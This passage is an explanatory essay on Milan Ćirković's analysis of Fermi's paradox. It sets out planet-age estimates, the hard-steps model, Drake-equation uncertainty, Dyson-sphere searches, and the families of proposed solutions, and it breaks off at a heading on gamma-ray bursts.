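# Ćirković on Fermi's paradox as the last challenge for Copernicanism

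## Why did Ćirković see an empty sky as a test of Copernicanism?

Fermi's paradox is that we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, even though ordinary scientific assumptions lead us to expect many of them, most far older than ours. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Researchers in astrobiology (the study of life in the universe) and SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) have since proposed dozens of solutions.

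Milan M. Ćirković, an astronomer at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, tried to organize those solutions. In *Fermi's Paradox – The Last Challenge for Copernicanism?* (2009) he argued that each broad class of them requires us to abandon some assumption that scientists normally rely on. One such assumption is Copernicanism, which holds that Earth, and we as observers, are typical or close to typical in place, time and other properties. He expanded the argument into a book, *The Great Silence* (2018). The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin had used that phrase in 1983 for the general form of the problem, which is that we see no visits, signals, artefacts or large-scale engineering anywhere we have looked.

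### From a lunch to an argument

In the summer of 1950, Fermi had lunch at Los Alamos with the physicists Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Herbert York. Americans were reporting many flying saucers, and a *New Yorker* cartoonist had just blamed little green men for the disappearance of New York's trash cans. The group discussed the saucers and faster-than-light travel, and at some point Fermi asked his question. He never published anything on the subject and died in 1954. Most of what we know about the lunch comes from letters that Eric Jones of Los Alamos obtained from Fermi's companions decades later and used in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985).

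The puzzle predates the lunch, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of space flight, discussed a similar one in 1933. Scientists and writers also discussed it in the 1960s, although critics sometimes suppose it was neglected until the 1970s. In *Velika tišina* (2020), the Serbian edition of his book, Ćirković points to the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, who discussed it in a 1962 monograph, and the novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote about the silence of the universe in 1964. The astronomer Fred Hoyle told the story of the lunch in a lecture that year, though he credited the question to Teller.

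Michael Hart turned the question into an argument in 1975. He started from what he called "Fact A", the absence of extraterrestrials from our surroundings, and considered four kinds of explanation: interstellar travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials choose not to come, they have not had time to arrive, or they came once and left. He rejected all four and concluded that nobody else exists in the Galaxy. Five years later, Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with what are now usually called von Neumann probes, machines that build copies of themselves from local material at each stop. He estimated that they could explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years.

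### The timescales

The argument works even if ships are slow. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship moving at 1% of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Hart assumed a tenth of light speed and estimated 650,000 to 2 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Settling the Galaxy takes longer than crossing it if the travellers have to stop, build and launch again, and nobody knows how they would travel. Ćirković therefore gives a range of 1 million to 100 million years for his "Fermi-Hart timescale", the time a civilization needs to spread through the Galaxy.

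Earth has had roughly its present mass for 4.46 billion years, at least 45 times the Fermi-Hart timescale, so anyone who was already out there has had ample time to arrive. But astronomers in Fermi's day had no data on the ages of habitable planets, so a sceptic could reasonably suppose that Earth was among the oldest. Everyone else would then be younger than us, and there would be no puzzle.

For Ćirković, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver closed off that escape in 2001. Lineweaver calculated that Earth-like planets began forming in the Galaxy more than 9 billion years ago and that their median age is 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years. (Later estimates shift the number somewhat.) Subtracting Earth's age gives

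6.4 − 4.46 ≈ 1.9 billion years, with an uncertainty of 0.7 billion.

The median Earth-like planet's head start of 1.9 billion years is between 19 and 1,900 times as long as a civilization would need to fill the Galaxy, according to the Fermi-Hart range. The head start is still long enough under less favorable estimates. At the low end of Lineweaver's uncertainty it is 1.2 billion years, twelve times the slowest Fermi-Hart figure, and 1.9 billion years is about six times Tipler's figure of 300 million. Ćirković concluded that the ordinary scientific picture "must be wrong", because it implies millions of planets inhabited by civilizations a billion years old or more.

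The arithmetic concerns only planets, though, so a conclusion about civilizations needs further premises. Ćirković's main contribution was to write them down.

### Five assumptions

Ćirković lists five assumptions. One is naive realism, which holds that the world is broadly as we observe it, so an empty-looking sky is empty. Without it, seeing nobody would not be evidence that nobody is there, since someone might be hiding or feeding us a false picture.

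Naturalism is the assumption that life and intelligence arose by natural causes alone. Such causes should operate wherever the same conditions recur, so naturalism gives us a reason to expect life elsewhere that a one-off miracle on Earth would not. Ćirković relies on the philosopher of science Iris Fry, who holds that any scientific account of life's origin presupposes continuity between inorganic matter and living things, and hence a high probability of life under suitable conditions.

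Under Copernicanism, we can then apply Earth's timetable to other planets. Earth took about four and a half billion years to produce a species with radio telescopes. If that pace is typical, a planet 1.9 billion years older than Earth reached the same stage 1.9 billion years ago. Ćirković cautions that a typical location is different from a random one. A random point in the universe would almost certainly fall in the void between galaxies, where no observers could exist. Observers can find themselves only in places that permit observers, a bias known as an observation selection effect, so the Copernican claim is that Earth is ordinary among those places.

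Gradualism is the assumption that the processes at work today also explain the past, without sudden large-scale breaks. It entered science through the geology of Charles Lyell in the 19th century. The argument depends on gradualism because it treats an older planet's extra age as extra time for life to develop. If catastrophes had repeatedly wiped out complex life across the Galaxy, a planet could be 6.4 billion years old and still have had less useful time than Earth.

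Non-exclusivity, by contrast, is a rule for choosing between explanations. Ćirković takes it from Brin, and it favors hypotheses that need few independent causes. His example of one that needs many is nuclear war. For it to explain the silence, every civilization would have to destroy itself, each for its own local reasons, on planets with unconnected histories. If 1,000 civilizations arose and each had a 99% chance of destroying itself, to use invented numbers, about ten would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be roughly 1 in 23,000. A gamma-ray burst is a brief and extremely energetic flash of radiation from a cosmic explosion. If one burst can cause mass extinctions over much of the Galaxy, it could affect many civilizations at once, with no need for a separate cause on each planet.

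In *The Great Silence*, the rule is closer to a claim about the world. Broderick (2019), reviewing the book, paraphrases it as the claim that diversity will prevail unless something enforces uniformity on a galactic scale. Either way, non-exclusivity mainly makes the contradiction harder to escape, rather than creating it, because it counts against the many solutions in which every civilization happens to behave alike.

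Given the timescales and the empty sky, these premises cannot all be true. We cannot tell from the observations alone which to drop, and Ćirković sorts the proposed solutions by the premise each one gives up. Copernicanism has a special place because it conflicts with the simplest solution, Hart's, which is that nobody else exists. If Hart is right and we keep realism and naturalism, then Earth is exceptional, because it achieved something that millions of older planets did not. Ćirković observed in 2009 that many astrobiologists had already accepted a version of this view, which is why he read the paradox as a challenge to Copernicanism. He preferred to keep Copernicanism and abandon gradualism, which he considered "by far the lowest price".

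### The dark sky and the silent one

Ćirković compares the problem with Olbers' paradox, an older puzzle in astronomy, following a 1992 paper by Iván Almár. If stars filled an infinite, unchanging universe evenly and had always shone, every line of sight would end on a star and the whole night sky would be bright. The sky is dark, so at least one of these assumptions is false. The main explanation is that stars have existed for only a finite time, too short for their light to fill space. Many people credit the expansion of the universe, which Ćirković calls an almost negligible factor. In the comparison, signals and visible works of old civilizations take the place of starlight, since we should expect to see many of them but see none.

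The comparison with Olbers' paradox explains why Ćirković regards a missing observation as informative. It is limited, though, because physicists can calculate how much light a star gives off, but nobody can do the same for the emissions of a billion-year-old civilization. Ćirković grants that Fermi's paradox is much less constrained than Olbers' and so allows more kinds of explanation.

The usual measure of how bright such a civilization should be is the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 and which ranks civilizations by the energy they use. A Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet, a Type II that of its star, perhaps by surrounding the star with collectors, and a Type III that of a whole galaxy. Humanity has not reached Type I. A Type III civilization should be visible from other galaxies. Astronomers have surveyed a huge volume of space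 without finding one, and Ćirković counts this failure among the reasons the paradox has grown worse since Fermi's day.

It follows that "they are not here" is only the narrowest way to state the problem. Ćirković separates three versions in the book:

- The proto version concerns Earth. The absence of extraterrestrials from our planet conflicts with our other assumptions.
- The weak version extends the absence to the whole Solar System, including any trace of past visits.
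- The strong version, which he identifies with the Great Silence, covers any intentional activity, manifestation or trace in our past light cone, meaning every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. Their absence conflicts with there being many civilizations and with "our conventional assumptions about their capacities".

Which answers work depends on the version of the paradox. If travel between the stars is impossible, that answers the proto and weak versions but not the strong one, since a civilization that never leaves home can still transmit or build something conspicuous. The strong version is also unusually hard to resolve. The astronomer Jason Wright, in a 2018 review of *The Great Silence*, notes that for Ćirković even the discovery of another intelligent species would not resolve the paradox. One faint neighbour would not explain why the sky isn't full of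 them, just as one visible star does not resolve Olbers' paradox.

### Is it Fermi's, and is it a paradox?

In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2015), Robert Gray, who had written a book on SETI, argued that the name is wrong on both counts. York remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that technological civilizations might not last long enough to attempt it. None of the three companions reported that Fermi doubted that extraterrestrials exist. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, in a paper by David Stephenson that connected it with Hart, and Gray preferred to call it the Hart-Tipler argument. He also feared the practical effects of Fermi's prestige lending weight to an argument Fermi never made. Senator William Proxmire had cited Tipler when he ended funding for NASA's SETI programme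 in 1981.

The historical half of this argument is weaker than it looks. York also recalled that Fermi estimated the chances of earthlike planets, life and lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have reached us long ago and many times over. Gray's excerpt leaves out this part, which is the reasoning behind the paradox.

Gray's logical objection is better. He says Hart's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, in which Hart assumes that extraterrestrials exist, derives that they must be here, and observes that they are not. Gray identifies four of its premises that nobody has established: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the colonized worlds, and that the colonized state would last for millions or billions of years. He also remarks that two centuries ago one could have said "they are not here" about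 dinosaurs.

Ćirković replied in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem – Under Whatever Label* (2016). He wrote that names in astronomy are often wrong and that this doesn't matter. Planetary nebulae have no connection with planets, and Kepler and Halley both had a better claim to Olbers' paradox than Olbers. He allowed that Fermi's problem need not be a purely logical paradox, but Olbers' paradox is not one either. His main point was that Gray had mistaken part of the problem for the whole. The infeasibility of interstellar travel is one candidate solution among many, and the Great Silence does not depend on travel at all. He added that new evidence had made the problem more serious, since astronomers knew of more than 3,000 planets around other stars by 2016, compared with about 350 when he wrote in 2009.

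This removes the need for Gray's four premises, which all concern colonization, but the strong version needs two of its own. Some old civilizations must have grown until their industry dominated the Galaxy's energy budget, and we must be able to notice. Wright complains that Ćirković asserts both "almost implicitly and certainly without justification". Gray had also raised the second point, since radio searches had covered only a small part of the spectrum. Ćirković's reply answers it for Type III civilizations and those approaching that level. But many civilizations could each stay near one star and use a modest share of its light without altering what those surveys found.

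## Does being typical mean that older civilizations should be visible?

Ćirković's argument is that older planets should have produced older civilizations, and that we should be able to see them. Astronomers have tested the claim about the planets' ages most thoroughly, and it holds up best.

### How old are the other Earths?

Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, started from the rate at which stars have formed over cosmic history and asked what share of them could have an Earth. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which astronomers call metals and which build up gradually as stars live and die. He therefore assumed that the chance of forming an Earth rises with a star's metal content. But metal-rich stars are also more likely to have a giant planet in a close orbit, and a giant that migrated inward would probably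 have destroyed any Earth in its path. He put the chance of such a giant at about 5% for a star like the Sun and above 95% for stars with more than 2.5 times its metal content. So

chance of having an Earth = chance of forming one × (1 − chance of losing it to a giant).

Combining this with the history of star formation gave an average age of 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years for Earth-like planets, with 74 ± 9% of them older than Earth.

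This figure is a mean for the whole Universe, but Ćirković presented it in 2009 as a median for the Milky Way, with a smaller margin of error. Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004) made a separate estimate for the Galaxy in *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*. They identified a ring about 23,000 to 29,000 light years from the Galactic centre as the region best suited to complex life, and found that 75% of its stars are older than the Sun, by about a billion years according to *Habitability on local, Galactic and cosmological scales* (2019). In *On the "Galactic Habitable Zone"*, Prantzos (2008) doubted that anyone could draw the ring's boundaries and thought the whole disk might be suitable. Still, a head start of a billion years is ten times the longest Fermi-Hart estimate.

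If anything, later models estimate that the other planets are older. Behroozi and Peeples (2015), in *On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation*, used planet counts from the Kepler space telescope and found that Earth formed after about 80% of the similar planets that now exist. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, estimate that rocky planets in the nearby Universe have a mean age of 7.3 billion years around Sun-like stars and 8.4 billion around red dwarfs. They attribute most of the difference from Lineweaver's estimate to his assumption that planet formation depends strongly on metals, which makes planets form later in his model. In the Galactic model of *Shaping Galactic Habitability* (2025), stars with habitable planets follow the history of star formation, with one group from each of the two phases in which the Galaxy's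 disk formed.

Measured ages are less decisive. In the two samples of *Where in the Milky Way Do Exoplanets Preferentially Form?* (2025), stars with low-mass planets have average ages of 5.8 ± 0.3 and 6.3 ± 0.6 billion years, which agrees with Lineweaver. But *Probing the Limits of Habitability* (2025) catalogues rocky planets at the right distance from their stars for liquid water, and only 22 of the 46 host stars with age estimates are nominally older than Earth. The catalogue consists of the planets that current instruments find most easily, so it does not represent the whole population well.

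Earth is therefore still a latecomer among existing planets, though early among all that will ever form. Behroozi and Peeples estimate that enough gas remains for Earth to have formed before 61% of the planets that will ever exist in the Milky Way and Andromeda, and before 92% of those in the Universe. They add that any species that develops quickly compared with the pace of star formation will find that its planet formed later than most existing ones. Our species took 4.6 billion years to develop, while the Milky Way would need about 20 billion to double its stars. This selection effect limits what we can infer about habitability from Earth's late formation, but the older planets still exist, and Ćirković's argument requires only that.

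The strong version of the paradox covers our whole past light cone, but distance reduces the number of older civilizations we should expect to see there, because we see remote galaxies as they were when they were young. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that rocky planets on the light cone are on average 1.7 billion years old, almost 3 billion years younger than Earth. Even so, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, estimate that the light cone contains about 10¹⁸ habitable Earths, of which a few times 10¹⁷ are older than ours.

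### From planets to observers

Old planets produce old civilizations only if planets produce civilizations reasonably often, and Earth's typicality does not settle how often that is. Behroozi and Peeples put the number of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way at about 10⁹. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each has a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ of ever producing a civilization. The expected number in the Galaxy is

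10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1.

Roughly one such galaxy in ten would contain a civilization, and about nine civilizations in ten would have a galaxy to themselves. Each of these lone civilizations would live on an ordinary suitable planet, count hundreds of millions of older suitable planets nearby, and find its galaxy silent. None could tell from its own existence whether the chance was 10⁻¹⁰ or one in ten, because either way observers live only where the event happened.

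Calling Earth "typical" can mean two things. Earth may be typical of suitable planets, in which case most of them produce observers on roughly our timetable. Or it may be typical of planets that have observers, which could be true however common or rare those planets are. The argument that older civilizations should be visible depends on the first claim, but once we allow for selection effects, as Ćirković himself recommends, our existence supports only the second.

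That weaker claim implies that if the Universe were only ever to have one civilization, it would be surprising to find it on a planet that formed before 92% of the rest. Behroozi and Peeples conclude that there is at most an 8% chance that we are the only civilization the Universe will ever have. But most of the planets still to come will form 100 billion years or more from now, so this result is no reason to expect other civilizations to exist today.

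Earth is not obviously typical as a planet, either. Zackrisson and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of rocky planets are in galaxies dominated by a spheroid of stars, unlike the disk-shaped Milky Way. If supernovae are as harmful to life as some models suggest, a randomly chosen habitable planet would have at least a 90% chance of being in an elliptical galaxy. They call this a mild violation of the Copernican principle.

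Paul Wesson suggested in 1990 that only a few civilizations lie within our cosmological horizon. Ćirković objected that such a low density is un-Copernican and begs the question, since something must make civilizations so rare. He is right that such rarity needs a mechanism, and the physicist Brandon Carter had proposed one in 1983.

In Carter's model, intelligence requires a few "hard steps", evolutionary events so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Imagine four that must happen in order, each with a 1% chance of happening in the time available. The chance of completing all four is about

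0.01⁴ ÷ 24 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where we divide by 24 because only one of the 24 possible orders will do. A handful of moderately unlikely events is thus enough to bring the chance close to the 10⁻¹⁰ of the example. The model also predicts timing. On the lucky planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to spread evenly over the habitable period, so the last of four comes on average four-fifths of the way through. Observers should find that they arrived late in their planet's life, as complex life did on Earth.

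Ćirković wrote in 2009 that research, including some of his own, had reduced confidence in this argument. Mills, Macalady and colleagues, including Jason Wright, who reviewed Ćirković's book, challenged it more broadly in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They propose that there were no hard steps, and that humans and some of the forms that preceded them each had to wait until the global environment had changed enough for them to live on Earth's surface. An innovation that appears only once in the record could still have been easy, for instance if the first lineage to make it shut out later competitors. They suggest that humans and their counterparts elsewhere may therefore be a probable outcome.

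Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that slow environmental change or a long series of easy steps that each take time could explain our late arrival. Watson still finds hard steps attractive, partly because they lead to the simplest explanation of Fermi's paradox. Using the silence as evidence in this way is fair, but it won't persuade anyone who explains the silence differently. Both models fit Earth's history, and we have no second planet on which to compare them.

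### Calculating with ignorance

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, asked what we should expect if we admit how little we know. They used the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R\* is the rate of star formation, f_p is the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. f_l is the fraction of those planets that develop life, f_i is the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is how long they remain detectable. People usually enter one best guess for each factor, which amounts to claiming certainty about it.

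Using a single estimate for each uncertain factor can greatly understate the chance of an empty galaxy. In a toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at each star, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

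For the real calculation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range reflecting current knowledge. The range for the origin of life was the widest by far, because nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has or how fast it could turn into life. They argued that reasonable estimates span at least 200 orders of magnitude, and they centred the range on one origin of life per planet, which is generous. The mean number of civilizations was 27 million per galaxy, but the median was 0.32. Before accounting for the silence, they gave a 52% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and 38% that we are alone in the observable Universe. When they used the spread of published guesses instead of their own ranges, the figures were 30% and 10%.

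The result depends mostly on how wide a range they gave for the origin of life. With every other factor set to the most optimistic published value, the chance of an empty Galaxy is still 41%. Ćirković would reject so wide a range. According to Wright, Ćirković holds in the book that modern astrobiology has narrowed every term of the Drake equation so much that the rare Earth idea has lost nearly all credibility.

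This is true of the terms that concern planets. For the origin of life, Ćirković took life's quick appearance on the young Earth as strong support for life on many planets. But if observers need billions of years to evolve, they will tend to find themselves where life started early, however rarely it starts. Sandberg and colleagues credit this point to Carter too. An early start is therefore some evidence that life starts easily, but much weaker evidence than it first appears.

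### Is a rare origin of life a miracle?

Ćirković also has a philosophical reason for rejecting very small probabilities. He builds on Fry's continuity thesis, which holds that science must treat life as highly probable under suitable conditions, and concludes that those who call life a "happy accident" hold an essentially creationist view.

He supports the charge with the example of a naturalist who puts the chance of life at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even under favourable conditions, but insists that it arose naturally. He argues that nobody can be so sure of naturalism that the chance of being wrong is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If natural and supernatural origins were the only options, a supernatural origin would therefore be more likely.

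The charge fails against the probabilities that matter most here, because a process can be entirely natural and still rare. An atom of uranium-238 has a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of decaying in the next second, but a gram of uranium contains so many atoms that about 12,000 of them do. Likewise, if each of 10¹⁸ habitable planets has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of producing a civilization, about 100 million civilizations will arise without any miracle. Most galaxies will still be empty, and observers will exist only where civilizations have arisen.

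The argument is stronger if the probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, because we would then expect no life anywhere in the observable universe. A naturalist would have to appeal to a vastly larger universe or decide that the estimate was wrong. This is a reason to distrust the lowest values in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's range, and perhaps to reduce their 38%, but it does not show that the Galaxy should be full.

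Ćirković concedes that the Rare Earth hypothesis, which holds that microbes are common and complex life is rare, escapes the strict form of the charge. Applying the charge to it would require extending the continuity thesis from life to intelligence, and he leaves open whether that is legitimate. But the paradox depends on this extension, because microbes don't build anything we could see from another star.

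### Would we notice them?

Even if old civilizations are common, the silence counts against them only if our searches would have found them, and radio searches probably wouldn't have. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled planets that move at random between four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" in which they can send and receive signals. They calculated the probability that at least one signal had reached Earth in the roughly 65 years we have been able to listen. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability was below 0.42. It was below 0.06 if planets generally need about 4.5 billion years to reach the Space Age, as Earth did. They conclude that if Earth's timeline is typical, the silence is probably no paradox, which is the reverse of Ćirković's reasoning.

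They get this result by limiting how far signals can be detected, and they regard hundreds of light years as generous. At the density of stars they use, a sphere 300 light years in radius contains fewer than 500,000 of the Galaxy's 100 billion or more stars. No civilization in their model settles other planets or builds anything visible from further away. The model can explain a lack of radio messages, but it does not address the strong version of the paradox.

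Ćirković also considers conventional radio searches fundamentally flawed. He prefers what he calls the Dysonian approach, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed in 1960 looking for the waste heat of industry. A civilization that surrounds its star with collectors (a Dyson sphere) can use the starlight, but the energy must eventually leave as heat. Collectors at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star would be near room temperature and glow in the infrared, so the star would look too faint in visible light and too bright in infrared. The method works even if nobody is trying to contact us. Ćirković also suggests looking for artificial objects passing in front of stars, strange lines in stellar spectra and radiation from burning antimatter.

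The Ĝ survey, to which Wright contributed, applied the idea to about 100,000 galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues report that it found no Type III civilization using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, and that only a small subset of the galaxies were consistent with more than 50%. At the rate of 0.1 civilizations per galaxy assumed above, those galaxies would have produced about 10,000 civilizations. Either hardly any of these came to dominate their galaxy and stayed dominant, or civilizations are rarer than the example assumes. But the survey is still compatible with many civilizations that use a smaller share of their galaxy's starlight.

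Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched the Milky Way for partial Dyson spheres in *Project Hephaistos*, combining data from the Gaia satellite with two infrared surveys, 2MASS and WISE. They started with about five million stars and ended with seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Dust around a star, or a dusty galaxy behind it, can produce the same excess infrared light as a partial Dyson sphere. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion reported later in 2024 that three of the seven have radio sources close to them in the sky. They suggested that distant, dust-shrouded galaxies had contaminated the infrared measurements, possibly for all seven. Nobody has shown that any of the candidates is artificial.

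These results bear on the two premises that Wright considers unjustified, one about energy use and one about detection. Wright's own solutions are that near-complete Dyson spheres may be rare for practical reasons, or that the Galaxy may only seem silent because we have barely begun to listen. He notes that Ćirković likes to repeat Kardashev's remark that nobody has really searched yet.

In 2009, Ćirković gave a reason to expect older civilizations to use more energy. Human technology has grown exponentially, and he saw no grounds to expect otherwise elsewhere. But in the same paper he rejected interstellar expansion as a default assumption, because an efficient civilization could live on local resources for cosmological lengths of time. A civilization that moved somewhere cold to run its computers would be even harder to see.

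Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much such assumptions matter. They start from a 52% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy. Seeing no civilization around 1,000 nearby stars raises it only to 53%. The Ĝ survey raises it to 66%, if there is an even chance that Type III civilizations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one. If civilizations would normally have spread to our part of the Galaxy by now, it rises to 99.6%. Any chance that we would systematically fail to recognize them moves the figure back towards 52%.

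Ćirković's best reply to Wright is non-exclusivity. Whatever keeps civilizations small or hidden has to work on all of them for billions of years, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. This argument is persuasive if the Galaxy has produced thousands of old civilizations, but if it has produced only two or three, they could all have stayed small by coincidence.

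## Which assumption does each family of solutions give up?

In 2009, Ćirković sorted most proposed solutions into three families. Solipsist solutions give up naive realism, Rare Earth solutions give up Copernicanism, and neocatastrophic solutions give up gradualism. In his shorthand, solipsists say extraterrestrials are already here, Rare Earth theorists say they do not exist, and neocatastrophists say something has so far kept them from arriving or showing themselves. He added a fourth family in the 2018 book.

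### Solipsist solutions

Solipsism is the doctrine that only one's own mind is certain to exist. Ćirković took the label from Carl Sagan and William Newman's 1983 paper criticizing Tipler. He applies it to the idea that extraterrestrials are or have been nearby and that our observations mislead us.

John Ball's zoo hypothesis (1973) is that advanced civilizations share a policy of staying out of newcomers' sight, for ethical, prudential or practical reasons. The novelist Stephen Baxter went further in 2000 with the planetarium hypothesis, in which the sky we observe is an illusion an advanced civilization built around us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that we may be living in a computer simulation. He had other reasons for proposing this, but it would also explain the silence. The simulation's builders could have left out extraterrestrials, just as astrophysicists leave out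 other stars when they simulate the inside of the Sun.

Ćirković mainly objects that most of these ideas are "untestable in principle". A civilization a billion years ahead of us could presumably hide from any search, so finding nothing would not count against the zoo hypothesis. The zoo and planetarium hypotheses also violate non-exclusivity, because they require every civilization to follow the same policy. The simulation hypothesis does not, and Ćirković allowed that it might be quite probable under some assumptions about the growth of computing. He still called the family "a council of despair", to be tried when everything else has failed.

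The planetarium and simulation hypotheses also cast doubt on the evidence behind the paradox, which is the measured ages of stars and planets. If the sky is a display, those ages may be part of it, and we would then have no reason to expect older civilizations. The zoo hypothesis doesn't cast doubt on the astronomy, so it at least answers the original question.

### Rare Earth solutions

The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued in *Rare Earth* (2000) that complex life needs an exceptional combination of circumstances. Ćirković lists their main conditions:

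- The planet orbits within a narrow range of distances from its star.
- A large moon steadies its axis and so its climate.
- A giant planet like Jupiter deflects comets and asteroids.
- Its interior holds enough uranium and thorium to drive plate tectonics, which helps to regulate carbon dioxide.
- Conditions allow a burst of diversification like the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared.

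Few planets are likely to meet every condition on such a list. Suppose a billion planets in the Galaxy orbit at the right distance, and each of the other four conditions holds independently on 1% of them. About ten planets would then have complex life. If Jupiter did not matter, the number would be 1,000.

Jupiter may not protect Earth from impacts. Ward and Brownlee relied on an estimate that it reduces them by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, according to Centauri Dreams' *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'* (2020). But Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones ran simulations in 2008 and 2009 and found that giant planets often greatly increase the number of impacts. Ćirković thought it hard to imagine a more damaging result for the Rare Earth view, if it held up. He also objected to the habit of imagining the Solar System without one feature while holding the rest fixed.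 Jupiter helped shape the system in which Earth formed, so without Jupiter, Earth might not exist.

In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković laid out the reasoning behind such lists. The argument is that Earth has some property that seems unlikely among Earth-like planets, so intelligent observers are unlikely to emerge elsewhere. This works only if observers need that property. For example, Earth has a large moon, but we can't tell from one inhabited planet whether observers could emerge without one.

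In *Permanence* (2002), the novelist Karl Schroeder developed a hint by the palaeontologist David Raup into a different explanation of why civilizations are rare. He treats intelligence as an adaptation like any other, which lasts only while it is useful in its environment. Conditions change over millions of years, and the descendants of toolmakers go back to relying on bodily adaptations to survive. Civilizations may therefore arise often, but few exist at any one time. Ćirković named this the "rare mind" hypothesis and placed it in the Rare Earth family.

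Ćirković objected to the adaptationist solution because a technological species need not keep evolving by natural selection as its ancestors did, and because extinct civilizations should have left large structures behind. Ćirković, Dragicevic and Beric-Bjedov (2005), in *Adaptationism fails to resolve Fermi's paradox*, judged the solution "ultimately quite unlikely".

Ćirković objects that this family of solutions makes Earth special and deprives SETI of its purpose. The objection is weaker if we require only that Earth be typical of planets with observers.

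### The phase transition

Neocatastrophic solutions draw on a change in geology. For over a century, most geologists followed Lyell and distrusted explanations that relied on sudden catastrophes. Such explanations became respectable again after 1980, when Luis Alvarez and colleagues presented evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. These solutions include nuclear self-destruction and killer probes, but in 2009 Ćirković favoured the phase transition hypothesis, in which catastrophes delayed intelligent life across the whole Galaxy until recently.

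James Annis, an astrophysicist at Fermilab, proposed the original version in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999). Astronomers would see about 300 gamma-ray bursts a year across the observable universe. Annis divided these among a billion galaxies and got an average of one burst per galaxy every 3 million years. He then assumed that the rate declines as fewer stars form:

rate at time t = initial rate × e^(−t/τ), with τ = 2.5 billion years.

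He assumed the universe is 15 billion years old (the modern figure is 13.8 billion) and found that bursts in our Galaxy now occur about 220 million years apart.

Annis explicitly assumed that each burst kills land life throughout the Galaxy. A burst at the Galactic centre would briefly deliver about a tenth as much energy to Earth as sunlight does. The atmosphere would block the gamma rays, but they could damage the ozone layer. Losing half the ozone would increase the most harmful ultraviolet light about fiftyfold.

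He estimated that land animals need about 200 million years to produce intelligence. If bursts come at random, the chance that one is followed by 200 million quiet years is

e^(−200/T),

where T is the average interval in millions of years. For T = 3 the chance is about 10⁻²⁹, and for T = 220 it is about 40%. Intelligence therefore goes from practically impossible to likely as the bursts become rarer. Annis compared this to water freezing once the temperature drops far enough. Civilizations should now be appearing all over the Galaxy, and they should fill it within another 100 million years.

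This removes the head start of older planets, because only the time since the last reset matters. It also gives SETI a reason to continue. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković argued that other civilizations would be similar in age to ours and therefore much more likely to be suitable partners for communication. But a 1% difference in pace over 200 million years would still put two civilizations 2 million years apart in age.

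The slow transition in Annis's model is a larger difficulty. Summed over the Galaxy's history, his formula predicts four or five earlier gaps between bursts of at least 200 million years, about half of which began more than 1.7 billion years ago. If older planets already had land animals, civilizations could have arisen in those gaps. Annis thought bursts were unlikely to kill an advanced civilization, so one that arose then could have filled the Galaxy long ago. The model does better if intelligence needs 400 million years, roughly as long as life has been on land, because the formula predicts fewer than one earlier gap of that length. But Annis considered 400 million years an overestimate.

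Ćirković conceded that pockets of old biospheres might escape the resets by chance, and he allowed that events other than gamma-ray bursts could cause resets. The problem remains, because under his own non-exclusivity rule a single early civilization could be enough to break the silence.

### How deadly are gamma-ray bursts?

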